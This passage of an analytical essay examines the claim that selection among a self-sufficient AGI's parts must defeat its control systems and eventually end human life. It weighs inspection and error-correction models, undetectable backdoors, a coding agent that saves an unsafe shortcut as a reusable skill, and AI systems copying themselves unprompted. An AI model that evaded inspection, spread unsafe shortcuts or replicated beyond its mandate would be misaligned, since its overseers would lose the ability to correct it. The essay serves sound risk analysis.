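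The analogy assumes that parts without safety controls leave more copies, which would happen only if the machinery that makes the copies doesn't require the controls. In the computer halls, the AGI could refuse to install any controller that lacked a limit on drying. A controller without the limit would then leave no copies, however well it protected the equipment. Also, people, unlike rats, know that parasites exist and can avoid infection by cooking meat thoroughly. An AGI that could compare its code with the original might do better still, though the comparison wouldn't reveal harmful effects of unchanged code in new surroundings.

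Petillo compares the process with cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that become cancerous, but some resist it and kill the body. Petillo leaves open whether an AGI would do better than the immune system because of its intelligence, or worse because of its size and complexity. Growth-oriented parts might also help the AGI as a whole survive, whereas tumours generally don't help the body.

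### Whether the conditions for selection hold

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin to AI. A population evolves by natural selection if its members differ (*variation*), if later versions resemble earlier ones (*retention*), and if some variants spread faster than others (*differential fitness*). None of these requires genes or sexual reproduction. Hendrycks points out that some retention occurs even when engineers train a new AI from scratch, because they reuse datasets, training environments and designs that worked before.

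Hendrycks mostly has whole AI agents in mind. He imagines companies telling their agents not to break the law, while less scrupulous competitors tell theirs not to get caught. The second group has more options and will tend to do better, so other companies copy those agents. Hendrycks calls the resulting behaviour selfish, but he doesn't mean that the agents intend to be selfish. Male lions that kill other males' cubs leave more offspring without aiming to. AI generations could also be very short, so a population of AIs might evolve much faster than animals do.

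Hendrycks's conclusion is much weaker than Landry's. He thinks selection will probably favour AIs that act against human interests, but he proposes ways to oppose it, including better-designed motives, limits on what AIs can do, and institutions that reward cooperation. He also accepts that global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection.

An equation by George Price, which Hendrycks cites, makes the role of the conditions clearer. Let z be a trait, such as how much a controller dries the air, and w the number of copies a controller leaves. The change in the average value of z from one generation to the next is

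Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of copies. The covariance term is positive if controllers that dry the air more leave more copies. In the other term, Δz is the average difference between a controller and its copies, so this term is negative if inspectors often reset the copies to a lower value. The equation shows that evolution doesn't depend on biology, as Hendrycks says. But it holds for any population, including one that engineers control completely, so it doesn't tell us whether selection or correction will win.

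*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes that a replicator able to copy itself perfectly would stop evolving. Computers can copy files almost perfectly, but Ellen still expects variation. Ellen defines AGI as machinery that learns, so some of its code has to change, and doubts that anyone can make perfect copies of hardware.

Even so, the three conditions have to hold for the same trait, and an AGI can learn without passing on everything it learns. For example, it could let its controllers learn on the job but load every replacement with the original settings. The controllers would then vary, but whatever each one learned would be lost when it was replaced. This would slow the AGI's improvement, and it wouldn't remove differences in the hardware.

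Today's AI systems already pass on some of what they learn. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) compares two AI agents that write software and come across the same unsafe shortcut. One uses it once and keeps no record, while the other stores it as a reusable skill, gets a high score and uses it again. A later model trained on that work may learn it too. The single skill spreads much as Landry and Ellen expect an AGI's parts to spread. But according to the paper, developers can prevent this by including security checks when they decide which changes to keep.

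### Whether designed changes count as evolution

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object to Hendrycks that engineers choose most changes to AI systems, which makes AI development look more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. According to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, whether an animal is domesticated depends on who controls its reproduction. Breeders don't let aggressive dogs reproduce, so competition among dogs to leave offspring hasn't made them all vicious.

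The debate resumed in April 2026, when the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry and two colleagues warned in *PNAS* that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, according to Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Their paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates the first with domestication and the second with going feral, and counts the iterative methods AI developers use today as domestication. The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* proposes that regulators restrict replication and change the selection pressures so they don't reward deception.

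Boudry also published a commentary in *PNAS*, arguing that the danger was further off than the paper suggested. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that even breeding can go wrong, because as AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. Müller and colleagues accept that this ability didn't evolve, but say it could let uncontrolled evolution begin. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but want measurable criteria for when a system has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

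A commenter on Boudry's blog suggests treating computer viruses as a natural experiment. Viruses have spread and changed since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, but they haven't taken over the internet. This is some evidence that self-copying software doesn't inevitably escape control, but it's weak evidence about AGI because viruses can't build or repair computers and a whole industry works to stop them.

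The breeding analogy is reassuring about AI that people supervise, but people won't be breeding the parts of a self-sufficient AGI. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. The AGI itself could still act as the breeder by deciding which of its parts to copy. Landry and Ellen think no AGI can keep this up, which brings the dispute back to step 5.

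### One system or a population of parts

A single unified AGI might seem to avoid the problem because it would have no competitors. This is a serious objection to Hendrycks, whose argument assumes many different AI agents. He thinks this is likely because AIs are already spreading gradually through the economy and because different users want different things from them.

Landry and Ellen's argument doesn't require more than one AGI. As Petillo explains, they treat any AGI as a population of components, whether or not it has rivals and however strictly it organises itself. The 10,000 controllers all belong to one AGI, and selection still acts on their settings. Ellen thinks people find this hard to see because humans have a skeleton and skin, so they naturally picture an AGI as a single being with a fixed boundary.

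But the parts of a system don't necessarily compete. A car has thousands of parts, and none of them affects how many copies a factory makes of the others. Cells do copy themselves, yet the cells in a human body mostly cooperate. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* describes changes like the one from single cells to bodies as the emergence of a new, higher-level unit of selection. Once whole bodies compete to leave offspring, selection favours bodies that keep their cells cooperating, so it can unify parts that would otherwise compete.

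"God Hates Singletons", a December 2023 essay in Palladium, argues that this kind of unity can't last in an AI that rules the world. Such an AI would be a *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a single agent in charge of everything. According to the essay, minds and states hold together only while they act against outside resistance, and a singleton would face none. It would still need specialised divisions, as a government needs an army and a treasury, and each would have its own practical interests even if they all shared the same ultimate values. With no common enemy, the divisions would compete for power, and the singleton would lose both its unity and its original values.

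The essay's examples are mostly human institutions, whose members had their own interests before they joined. Two data centres running the same code needn't start with separate interests. The essay replies that researchers have failed to design agents that can provably trust each other, and that theorems such as Löb's suggest this may be impossible.

In one simple case, however, Löb's theorem helps. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The programs' formal system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate, and they do. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out provable cooperation, though this example doesn't show that the divisions of a real AGI would stay united for centuries.

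The essay then concludes that AGI will cause human extinction if it works, but disunity alone doesn't establish that. Human societies have always been divided, and if an AGI lost its original values, the essay's argument wouldn't establish what the AGI's conflicting parts would do to the air and water.

The point about outside rivals is stronger, and it helps Landry and Ellen answer the comparison with bodies. Bodies can suppress harmful cells because, for hundreds of millions of years, bodies that did this badly left fewer offspring. A lone AGI would have no such history and no competitors, so selection between AGIs couldn't preserve its unity. Its designers would have to build in a mechanism to suppress harmful variants from the start, and the AGI would have to keep that mechanism working as every part wore out and was replaced.

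## Whether control can hold against selection

A lone AGI would have to suppress harmful variants for as long as the machinery lasted. Landry and Ellen think it would fail because it could control too few of the machinery's effects. An AGI can control only what it can sense, compute and correct, but selection acts on any physical effect that helps a part last longer or leave more copies, whether or not anyone has measured it. Ellen calls this gap a fundamental inequality and expects it to widen as an AGI grows, because more parts can interact in more ways.

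A thermostat can keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees even though it can't forecast the weather or track air molecules, and can only turn the heating on or off. It does this by measuring the temperature every few minutes and reacting. Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly define safety as staying inside a desired set of states, so limits on exact prediction matter to the argument only if they also prevent an AGI from keeping conditions within bounds.

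Yampolskiy quotes the physicist David Wolpert's conclusion that no control device can be both "infallible" and "general-purpose". An AGI that looked after a planet would have to be fairly general, but it wouldn't have to be infallible.

### The limits at each stage

Ellen's control loop has five steps (detect, model, simulate, compare and correct), and Ellen cites limits on all of them.

**Detect.** Sensors are noisy, but if their errors are random and independent, averaging 100 readings makes the typical error ten times smaller. Effects that nobody has thought to measure are a harder problem. Companies began selling CFCs as coolants around 1930 because the gases were stable and non-toxic. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments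 agreed to cut production two years later. The harm went unnoticed for over forty years, as Ellen would expect, but people found it in time to reverse it.

W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, published his law of requisite variety in 1956. Suppose a regulator has R possible responses to D possible disturbances, and different disturbances met with the same response always lead to different outcomes. Then at least D/R different outcomes are possible, however the regulator chooses its responses. With 12 disturbances and 4 responses, it must use at least one response for 3 or more disturbances, which lead to 3 or more different outcomes.

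This regulator must sometimes fail if only one outcome is acceptable, but it may always succeed if three are. A thermostat can work with fewer internal states than its surroundings, so the law can't require a controller to have more, although people sometimes summarise it that way. The thermostat works because a wide range of room conditions is acceptable and the walls keep out most of the weather. It also acts repeatedly, and ten on-or-off decisions in a row give it 1,024 possible responses. Minimal safety also allows a huge number of acceptable outcomes, so the law alone doesn't rule it out.

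Roger Conant and Ashby added the good regulator theorem in a 1970 paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." Ellen interprets the theorem as a limit on how well an AGI can represent a world more complex than itself. But the theorem applies only to regulators that make outcomes as predictable as possible without needless complexity. It shows that such a regulator always responds in the same way to the same state of the system.

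johnswentworth (2023), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator can do this without reconstructing the system's variables internally. He gives a modified theorem, in which a limit on the information a regulator can carry forces the best simple regulator to build a model. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* also criticises the original paper for misleading claims and for not stating clearly what it proves.

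In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, the control engineer Eykhoff (1994) used examples from optimal control to defend the need for models. But keeping a system within bounds is easier than controlling it optimally. A controller with four well-chosen numbers can balance an upright pole, and it would be a stretch to call those numbers a model of the pole. An AGI would surely need models of the atmosphere and much else, but none of these results shows that the models must be complete.

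One known weakness of feedback does support Ellen's argument. Some controllers keep updating their estimates of how a system behaves while they control it. If they hold the system very steady, its readings give little information about how it would respond to a shock. The estimates can then drift until the system swings wildly for a while, which engineers call bursting. The swings provide new information, and the controller recovers. If an AGI kept the climate very steady, its estimates of how to rescue the climate might drift in the same way, and people might not survive the swings. Engineers can reduce this problem by slightly disturbing a system on purpose, but few people would want to do that to the climate.

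Chaos makes some predictions unreliable no matter how intelligent the system running the simulation is, as the research group AI Impacts explained in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a billion times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 60 days, because 30 doublings multiply an error by about a billion.

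Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* contrasts a gas in a box with three bodies orbiting each other. The gas's pressure is easy to predict because the movements of its molecules average out, while small errors in predicting the three bodies' paths grow exponentially. Petillo asks which of these the world resembles. The answer depends on what one wants to predict. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a particular day in 2080, but July that year will almost certainly be warmer there than January.

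A controller also doesn't have to predict what would happen if it did nothing. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) starts from the textbook point that feedback can change how a system behaves. Suppose the range of places where a ball might be doubles every second. Each sensor report of whether the ball is in the left or right half of that range cuts the range in half. One report a second is just enough to keep the range from growing, and a slightly higher rate leaves some capacity to handle new disturbances. Control theorists have proved similar thresholds for many unstable systems. The controller of a chaotic system therefore has to measure and act quickly enough, but it doesn't have to predict far ahead.

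Ellen asks how an AGI could weigh many different kinds of effect against each other, and mentions the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. No known method solves it quickly in every case. An AGI trying to bring about the best possible world might face a similar problem. But checking for minimal safety is more like checking that a packed bag weighs less than 20 kilograms, which is easy. The AGI would need to compare temperature, oxygen, toxins and so on with their limits. It could still leave something important off the list, as people did with ozone.

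Every correction takes time. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes, too fast for any human to respond in time.

An AGI could quarantine new code until it had inspected it. Ellen objects that the inspecting program would run on the same connected machinery, and couldn't learn all the new code's effects without running it alongside everything else. The inspecting program would also need updates to understand new kinds of code. These are good reasons to expect a quarantine to miss some harmful variants. Whether those variants take over depends on how fast they spread and whether later inspections can catch them.

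### Removing variants as they spread

Suppose an AGI's machinery replaces all of its parts once per cycle. One part in a million carries a harmful variant, and the machinery copies these parts 1% more often than ordinary ones. After n cycles, the ratio of variants to ordinary parts is

1.01ⁿ / 1,000,000.

The variants make up half the population when this ratio reaches 1, which takes about 1,390 cycles.

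Now suppose that inspectors remove 2% of the variants in each cycle and replace them with ordinary parts. The number of variants is then multiplied by about 1.01 × 0.98 = 0.9898 per cycle, so they die out. Inspection works even though it misses 98% of the variants in any one cycle, because the inspectors get another chance to catch each surviving line of copies in the next cycle.

New copying errors prevent the inspectors from ever eliminating the variants, but the inspectors still keep them rare. If one ordinary part in a million turns into the variant in each cycle, the variants settle at about one part in 10,000, where removals balance new arrivals.

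The outcome is different if inspectors can never detect some variants. Suppose one in a thousand of the original variants has a form that inspectors can't recognise, and its copies inherit that form. This hidden group starts at one part in a billion of the population and grows by 1% per cycle, so it reaches half the population after about 2,080 cycles. That takes over two thousand years if the machinery replaces its parts annually, or 40 years if it replaces them weekly.

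A different inspection method might catch most of the hidden group. If it also missed one variant in a thousand, and its blind spots were independent of the first method's, the remaining group would start at one in a trillion. According to the formula, this would delay a takeover by only about 690 more cycles. But a population of a billion parts would contain, on average, only a thousandth of such a part, so the group probably wouldn't exist at the start. It could still arise later. In practice, two methods also often share blind spots.

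Many rare variants also die out by chance. In a standard model from genetics, a single new variant with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of becoming established. Whatever keeps parts hidden may also reduce the number of copies they leave. A 1% reduction would cancel a 1% advantage, since 1.01 × 0.99 is just below 1.

Landry and Ellen's argument therefore works only if every AGI has some class of variants that is harmful, heritable and undetectable. It is difficult for a variant to be both deadly to everyone and undetectable, because anything that makes the Earth uninhabitable has to change the air, water, temperature, food supply or something else that life needs. An AGI could monitor these conditions without knowing which of its parts were changing them. If it noticed the damage when the variants made up 1% of its parts, it would have about 460 cycles before they made up half.

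The AGI might still react too late. The damage could continue after its cause had stopped, or the AGI could take too long to find the cause. This danger is serious, but nobody has shown that every AGI must react too late.

### Reasons to think control can last

In lectures in 1952, von Neumann showed how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Suppose three copies of a circuit each give a wrong answer with probability 0.001, and the machine goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is

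3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about three in a million. The circuit that counts the votes can also fail, so von Neumann duplicated those circuits too. He found that the whole system could be very reliable as long as each component's error rate was below a certain threshold.

Voting is much less reliable when the circuits' errors are not independent. Suppose 1% of each circuit's errors have a cause that affects all three at once, such as a shared design flaw. Those errors alone produce ten wrong votes in a million, over three times as many as the independent errors do.

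In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that error correction could let an institution with AGI pursue the same values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The institution would store descriptions of its values in many places and repair any copy that changed. It could also store AIs that understood those values, and run fresh copies of them to settle disputes about what the values required. Human institutions can't do this, because their founders die and different people replace them.

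Their argument assumes that engineers can give an AGI the chosen values and that no rival can overthrow the institution. An institution could also preserve terrible values in the same way. Preserving good values wouldn't be enough to preserve the Earth, because an AGI could want the Earth to stay habitable for a million years and still ruin it through an effect it had overlooked. But stable values would help, because an AGI that kept this goal would always have a reason to look for such effects.

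Cancer gives some evidence about control in living things. A cancer cell is a harmful variant that passes on its changes and multiplies faster than its neighbours, which is close to what Landry and Ellen describe. A human has at least a thousand times as many cells as a mouse and lives about thirty times as long. If every cell had the same chance of becoming cancerous each year, people would get far more cancer than mice do, but the two species' lifetime risks are broadly similar. This is called Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto.

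Larger animals seem to have better defences against cancer. Elephants have about twenty copies of a gene that helps to stop or kill damaged cells, while humans have one. Biologists disagree about whether larger species get slightly more cancer, but the risk clearly doesn't grow in proportion to the number of cells. So control can still hold when a system has more parts.

These defences evolved through competition between animals, which a lone AGI would lack, and even with them every animal eventually dies. Species last longer partly because each new animal grows from a single fertilised cell, which leaves behind nearly all of its parents' tumours. An AGI could do something similar by periodically rebuilding its parts from a trusted master design. A few cancers still outlive their hosts by spreading directly from one animal to another, including one in dogs that is thousands of years old.

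### What error correction might miss

Ellen accepts that error correction works for stored bits, and that backups work well in aircraft, where the software doesn't constantly change. But a stored bit is wrong if it differs from the original, so a computer can fix it without interpreting it. A newly learned skill has no original to compare it with, so an AGI has to work out what the skill does in the world to decide whether it is an error, and no error-correcting code can do that.

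In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a defender of the argument cites the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024. Boeing and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented this, and both were supposed to have become more careful after two earlier crashes. The commenter imagines a distracted worker forgetting some bolts and another worker failing to inspect them. The commenter grants that more intelligence usually improves control, but argues that control still fails wherever nobody thought to look, and that layering control processes doesn't fix this.

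This is a good argument against infallible control. But nobody died in the accident, and airlines then inspected similar aircraft and found loose bolts on some. Another commenter in the same discussion points out that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates. They pay for backups and keep the systems well below their limits, so that small errors cancel out instead of building up. An AGI could do this too, for example by expanding slowly and rarely changing the parts responsible for safety.

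Ellen also argues that error correction selects for whatever it misses, which is true in the example above. Hidden variants would remain one in a thousand of all variants without inspectors, but would eventually make up nearly all the surviving variants with them. But the inspectors don't make the hidden variants grow faster. With inspection, variants take about 2,080 cycles to reach half the population, rather than about 1,390.

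Inspection could help hidden variants spread faster by removing the visible ones, if those were their main competitors. Antibiotics can similarly help resistant bacteria grow by killing ordinary bacteria and leaving more food for the resistant ones.

In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed that whoever trains an AI model can plant a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes the model misbehave. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test can find the trigger. Ellen cites such backdoors as evidence that inspectors can't find every harmful variant. But a person has to design this kind of backdoor, so the result doesn't show that unplanned variation produces similar ones.

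An AGI could also remove a variant without finding it. Suppose it rebuilt every part from the master design every 500 cycles, including parts that seemed fine. The hidden group in the example could grow by a factor of about 145, from one part in a billion to roughly one in seven million, before the next rebuild eliminated it.

Ellen would say that an AGI has to keep learning and can't always return to an old design. The factories that rebuild it would also be made of parts that vary. These are real difficulties, but the AGI could check some of what it had learned and add it to the master design, and it could test new factories against old ones. Whether this would be good enough for centuries is an engineering question that nobody can answer yet.

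Kwa asks why errors in chip factories don't build up until everyone dies. Ellen replies that deliberate correction is only part of the reason. A factory that poisoned too many of its own or its suppliers' workers would lose the people it needed to operate, so the human economy filters out many deadly ways to run a factory, even when nobody has identified the danger. Self-sufficient machinery would have no such filter and would rely entirely on deliberate control.

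This is a good reason not to assume that an AGI would be as safe as today's factories. But CFCs got through the economic filter because they were harmless to the workers who made them. Scientists had to notice the damage and governments had to act on it. Losing the filter would make an AGI more dangerous, but it wouldn't show that deliberate control must fail.

*Designing for perpetual control* includes a related objection, that humanity is also a constantly learning system that has to control itself, so the same reasoning should apply to people. Ellen has answered a similar comparison, with democracy, by saying that humans have similar needs. If people ruin the atmosphere, they kill themselves, while machinery might do very well without it. This is plausible, but it relies on the separate premise that machines and living things need different conditions.

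### The hashiness model

The inequality between selection and control would be more convincing as a theorem, and Landry and Sandberg developed the "hashiness" model to try to prove it as one. The name comes from hash functions, which scramble a file into a short string of bits. With a good hash function, changing one letter of the file changes about half of those bits, and the only known way to predict the result is to run the function.

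In *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, Sandberg proposes a model in which functions would represent the AGI and its alignment system, and would scramble information to varying degrees. The model is meant for analysing the thesis that the resources needed to guarantee the desired behaviour become unattainable as that behaviour becomes more complex and abstract.

Suppose that each of an AGI's possible actions is a long string of bits, and that half of them are lethal. If the lethal ones are exactly those that start with 1, a checker can block them all by reading a single bit. If they are instead those whose hash ends in 1, they are scattered among the safe ones, and changing any bit of a safe action might make it lethal. A checker too small to compute the hash can do little better than chance.

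Ellen asks which case is more like the real world, that is, how thoroughly an AGI's lethal outputs mix with its harmless ones, and whether a control system simpler than the AGI can tell them apart.

A proof that small checkers fail on most functions would not be surprising, because Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all functions on long strings of bits require enormous circuits. But the functions that matter in engineering are rarely typical. For example, whether people can survive at a given temperature does not vary unpredictably from one value to the next, as the output of a hash does. If they can survive at 20 degrees and at 22, they can survive at 21.

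An AGI also wouldn't have to classify all of its possible actions. Suppose that lethal and safe actions are thoroughly mixed, except that every action starting with ten zeros is safe. The AGI could use only those actions. To support the impossibility claim, a theorem would have to show that no self-sufficient AGI can sustain itself using only such a safe set, or that selection would always lead it to take actions outside that set.

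When the project's team advertised for collaborators, it hoped to draft a paper with the model and any proof by the following April. Ellen later reported that Sandberg and two mathematicians were formalising the model. Nobody seems to have published such a proof, though unpublished drafts may exist. For now, the model is a useful way to state the disagreement, but it doesn't settle it.

### Bounded alignment

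One can agree with Ellen that control will always be incomplete and still not expect extinction. In *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025), an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, proposes that AGI should behave in ways that are almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. Minai thinks we should expect no more of AGI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

Minai argues that the abilities that make an AGI useful also make it unsafe. A robot in a nursing home would need to make its own decisions, invent plans and keep learning, because its designers couldn't anticipate every situation. The same abilities would let it deceive or hurt people. Continued learning could gradually erase the good behaviour it started with, so factory tests wouldn't guarantee how it behaved later.

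Minai doesn't conclude that alignment is hopeless. He suggests teaching values in stages from the beginning, as parents do with children, instead of training a powerful model first and correcting its behaviour afterwards. He also recommends built-in features that limit misbehaviour or reveal it early, and designs similar enough to living minds that people and AGIs can understand each other. But he accepts that even deeply learned values could fail under stress or as conditions change.

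This seems a more sensible response to incomplete control than assuming either perfect safety or certain disaster. But "almost always acceptable" limits only how often an AGI misbehaves, not how much damage it does. If an AGI took a billion actions a day and one in a million was unacceptable, it would take a thousand unacceptable actions a day. That might be tolerable if each were as minor as a rude remark or a broken window.

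The comparison with people and animals works partly because a badly trained dog can do only limited harm. Brcic and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic outcome as a state from which a return to the desired states is impossible. Bounded alignment would therefore be enough for minimal safety only if people or machines could still correct the rare failures. Minai expects millions or billions of separate AGI agents, which might keep many failures local but would also give selection more agents to act on.

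## Whether a small risk becomes certain over time

An AGI that is almost always safe might go a year, or a century, without killing everyone, but a persistent AGI has to manage this every year. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can expect this of any machine, because a single failure is enough, however good its record was before.

### The perpetual-safety argument

The owner of a hacked bank account can order a new card, but Yampolskiy points out in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* that extinction allows no second attempt.

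*Why They Disagree*, which used language models to extract arguments from the podcast, lists the premises behind Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion. In slightly shortened form, they are:

- Perpetual motion is impossible, and permanent control of a superintelligence would be a kind of perpetual safety machine.
- AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves, and will have to deal with a changing world and malicious people.
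- Guaranteeing permanent safety means writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs.
- Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
- Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, especially for a system that modifies itself.
- Such a system can store parts of its code outside itself, so guarantees about its properties won't last.
- There is no second chance after extinction.

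Yampolskiy never stated the fourth premise. The language models inferred it from the rest, and it seems a fair reading.

The conclusion of Yampolskiy's argument is that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. To show that disaster must follow, he would also have to show that bugs eventually kill everyone, and most bugs don't. Suppose an AGI develops a thousand serious faults a year, and each has a one in ten million chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The risk is then about 0.01% a year. Engineers could reduce it by preventing faults or making them easier to survive, even if they never eliminated every bug.

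*Why They Disagree* compares Yampolskiy's views with those of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who considers such fears overstated. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and expects many good AIs to contain the damage from a bad one. He also argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. That history is weak evidence here, because people found them after surviving the first failures.

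### Multiplying the yearly risks

Let hₙ be the hazard in year n, meaning the probability of irreversible failure that year if none has happened before. The probability of getting through N years is

S(N) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_N).

If an AGI has the same chance h of irreversible failure every year, its chance of lasting N years without one is (1 − h)^N, which approaches zero as N grows, however small h is. At 0.1% a year, the chance is about 90% for a century, 37% for a thousand years, and about one in 22,000 for ten thousand years. Yampolskiy's argument is correct for constant hazards like this.

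But the hazard might fall. *Survival Strategies* (2008) considers a case in which the chance of surviving is p in the first year, p^b in the second, p^(b²) in the third and so on, where b is less than 1. The chance of surviving for ever is then

p^(1 + b + b² + …) = p^(1/(1 − b)).

With p = 0.999 and b = 0.99, the exponent is 100, so the risk over the whole future is the same as the risk over 100 years at the starting hazard. Since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.90, a hazard that starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 1% of itself each year leaves about a 90% chance of never failing.

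A hazard that falls too slowly also leaves no chance of surviving for ever. Suppose it is 1/1000 in the first year, 1/1001 in the second, 1/1002 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving N years is then 999/(999 + N), which is about a half after a thousand years and a tenth after nine thousand. It approaches zero as N grows. In general, if no single year is certain to be fatal, the chance of surviving for ever is above zero exactly when the sum of the yearly hazards, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …, is finite.

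The table compares five invented hazards:

| Yearly hazard | Survive 100 years | Survive 500 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92%, constant | 40% | 1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0 |
| 0.01%, constant | 99% | 95% | 90% | 0 |
| 0.1%, shrinking by 1% of itself a year | 94% | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.01%, growing by 1% of itself a year | 98% | 24% | almost 0 | 0 |

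The convergence claim therefore needs more than a hazard above zero. It requires the hazards of every possible AGI to add up without limit.

### What would make the hazard fall or rise

The hazard would fall if people or the AGI found and removed causes of failure faster than new ones appeared. Estimates of the hazard can also fall as people learn how safe the design is. Suppose a design is equally likely to have a constant hazard of 1% a year or no hazard. After a century without failure, the probability that it has no hazard rises from 50% to 73%.

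Redundancy can also reduce the hazard. Something with a fixed chance of dying in each period will almost certainly die eventually. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) show in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* that it can have some chance of surviving for ever if it keeps copies of itself in different places and each copy's risk is independent of the others'. The number of copies must keep growing, but only with the logarithm of time.

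For example, suppose each copy has a 10% chance of being lost in a given year, and the survivors replace any losses at the end of it. Three copies are all lost in the same year with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. Start with three and add two more in year 10, two in year 100, two in year 1,000 and so on. The total hazard is then

9 × 0.1³ + 90 × 0.1⁵ + 900 × 0.1⁷ + … = 0.01,

so the chance of surviving for ever is about 99%. Even in year one million, only 15 copies are necessary.

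Backups protect an AGI's software better than they protect people, who have only one Earth to live on. Engineers could add independent safeguards, so that a disaster happens only if all of them fail together. But safeguards on one planet share a climate, an economy and probably some design flaws. If an event that defeats all of them at once happens on average once in ten thousand years, the risk of disaster stays at least 0.01% a year, however many safeguards there are.

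Landry and Ellen expect the hazard to rise because an AGI's parts can interact in more ways as it grows, and because faults that inspections can't detect remain. On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry compared human oversight to a leaky barrier. People may plug the leaks they notice, but others appear, and each leak makes the machinery slightly better at lasting and expanding. Landry calls this a ratchet because the gains build up and don't reverse.

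If that is right, an early period without disaster would be little reassurance about later risk. In the last row of the table, the risk is under 2% over the first century but 76% over five centuries. The opposite pattern is just as easy to model, and the mathematics alone can't determine which one a real AGI would follow. That depends on whether correction can keep up with selection.

### Landry's estimate of 500 years

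If Landry's estimate of extinction in under 500 years means a 99% chance within that time, a constant yearly risk would have to be about 0.92%. On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry also doubted that the risk over the next thousand years could be below 99.99%, which implies the same yearly risk. If the yearly risk were 0.01%, the chance of surviving 500 years would be 95%.

Yampolskiy puts the odds of superintelligence killing everyone within a hundred years even higher, at over 99%, according to the host of a podcast by the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group. A constant risk of about 4.5% a year would produce that probability. But Yampolskiy also worries about AIs that turn on people deliberately, so the two estimates don't measure the same danger.

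*The Control Problem* gives two reasons for Landry's figure besides the reuse of existing code and the speed of hardware production. Standard hardware lets code spread without moving much matter. Conditions on Earth are also further from what machines need than from what living things need, so machines would change them more.

These are reasons to think selection among machines could be much faster than biological evolution, which took 3.7 billion years to produce a species that causes mass extinctions. But shortening 3.7 billion years to 500 requires a process over seven million times faster, and Ellen doesn't give a number for any of these reasons. The last one concerns how far conditions would move, not how quickly. Fast copying would also help an AGI spread repairs.

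Landry's estimate of 500 years is a guess for now, because the answer depends heavily on details nobody knows. In the inspection example, hidden variants with a 1% advantage needed about 2,080 cycles to make up half of all parts. If the machinery replaces its parts every three months, that is about 520 years, close to Landry's estimate. If the advantage is only 0.1%, it is about 5,200 years.

The risk would start to accumulate only when machinery became self-sufficient. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* that this is more likely than not to happen within ten years.

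A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* supposed that the argument's proofs were correct but relied on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. The commenter asked whether disaster would come before the heat death of the universe. The commenter thought disaster would occur on a timescale that mattered only if the superintelligence were incompetent, in that it put too little effort into finding and correcting harmful changes.

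Petillo replied that the arguments don't assume infinite time, or periods too long to matter. In Petillo's view, the AGI would fail because the task is impossible. But Ellen defines convergence as a probability approaching certainty over a period that is infinite in theory. A constant hazard of one in a million a year fits that definition, yet leaves a 99.95% chance of surviving 500 years. To support a claim about centuries, Landry and Ellen would need a lower limit on the hazard.

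The commenter also conceded too much. As the falling hazard shows, something can be possible every year for ever and still probably never happen.

### Whether an AGI would switch itself off

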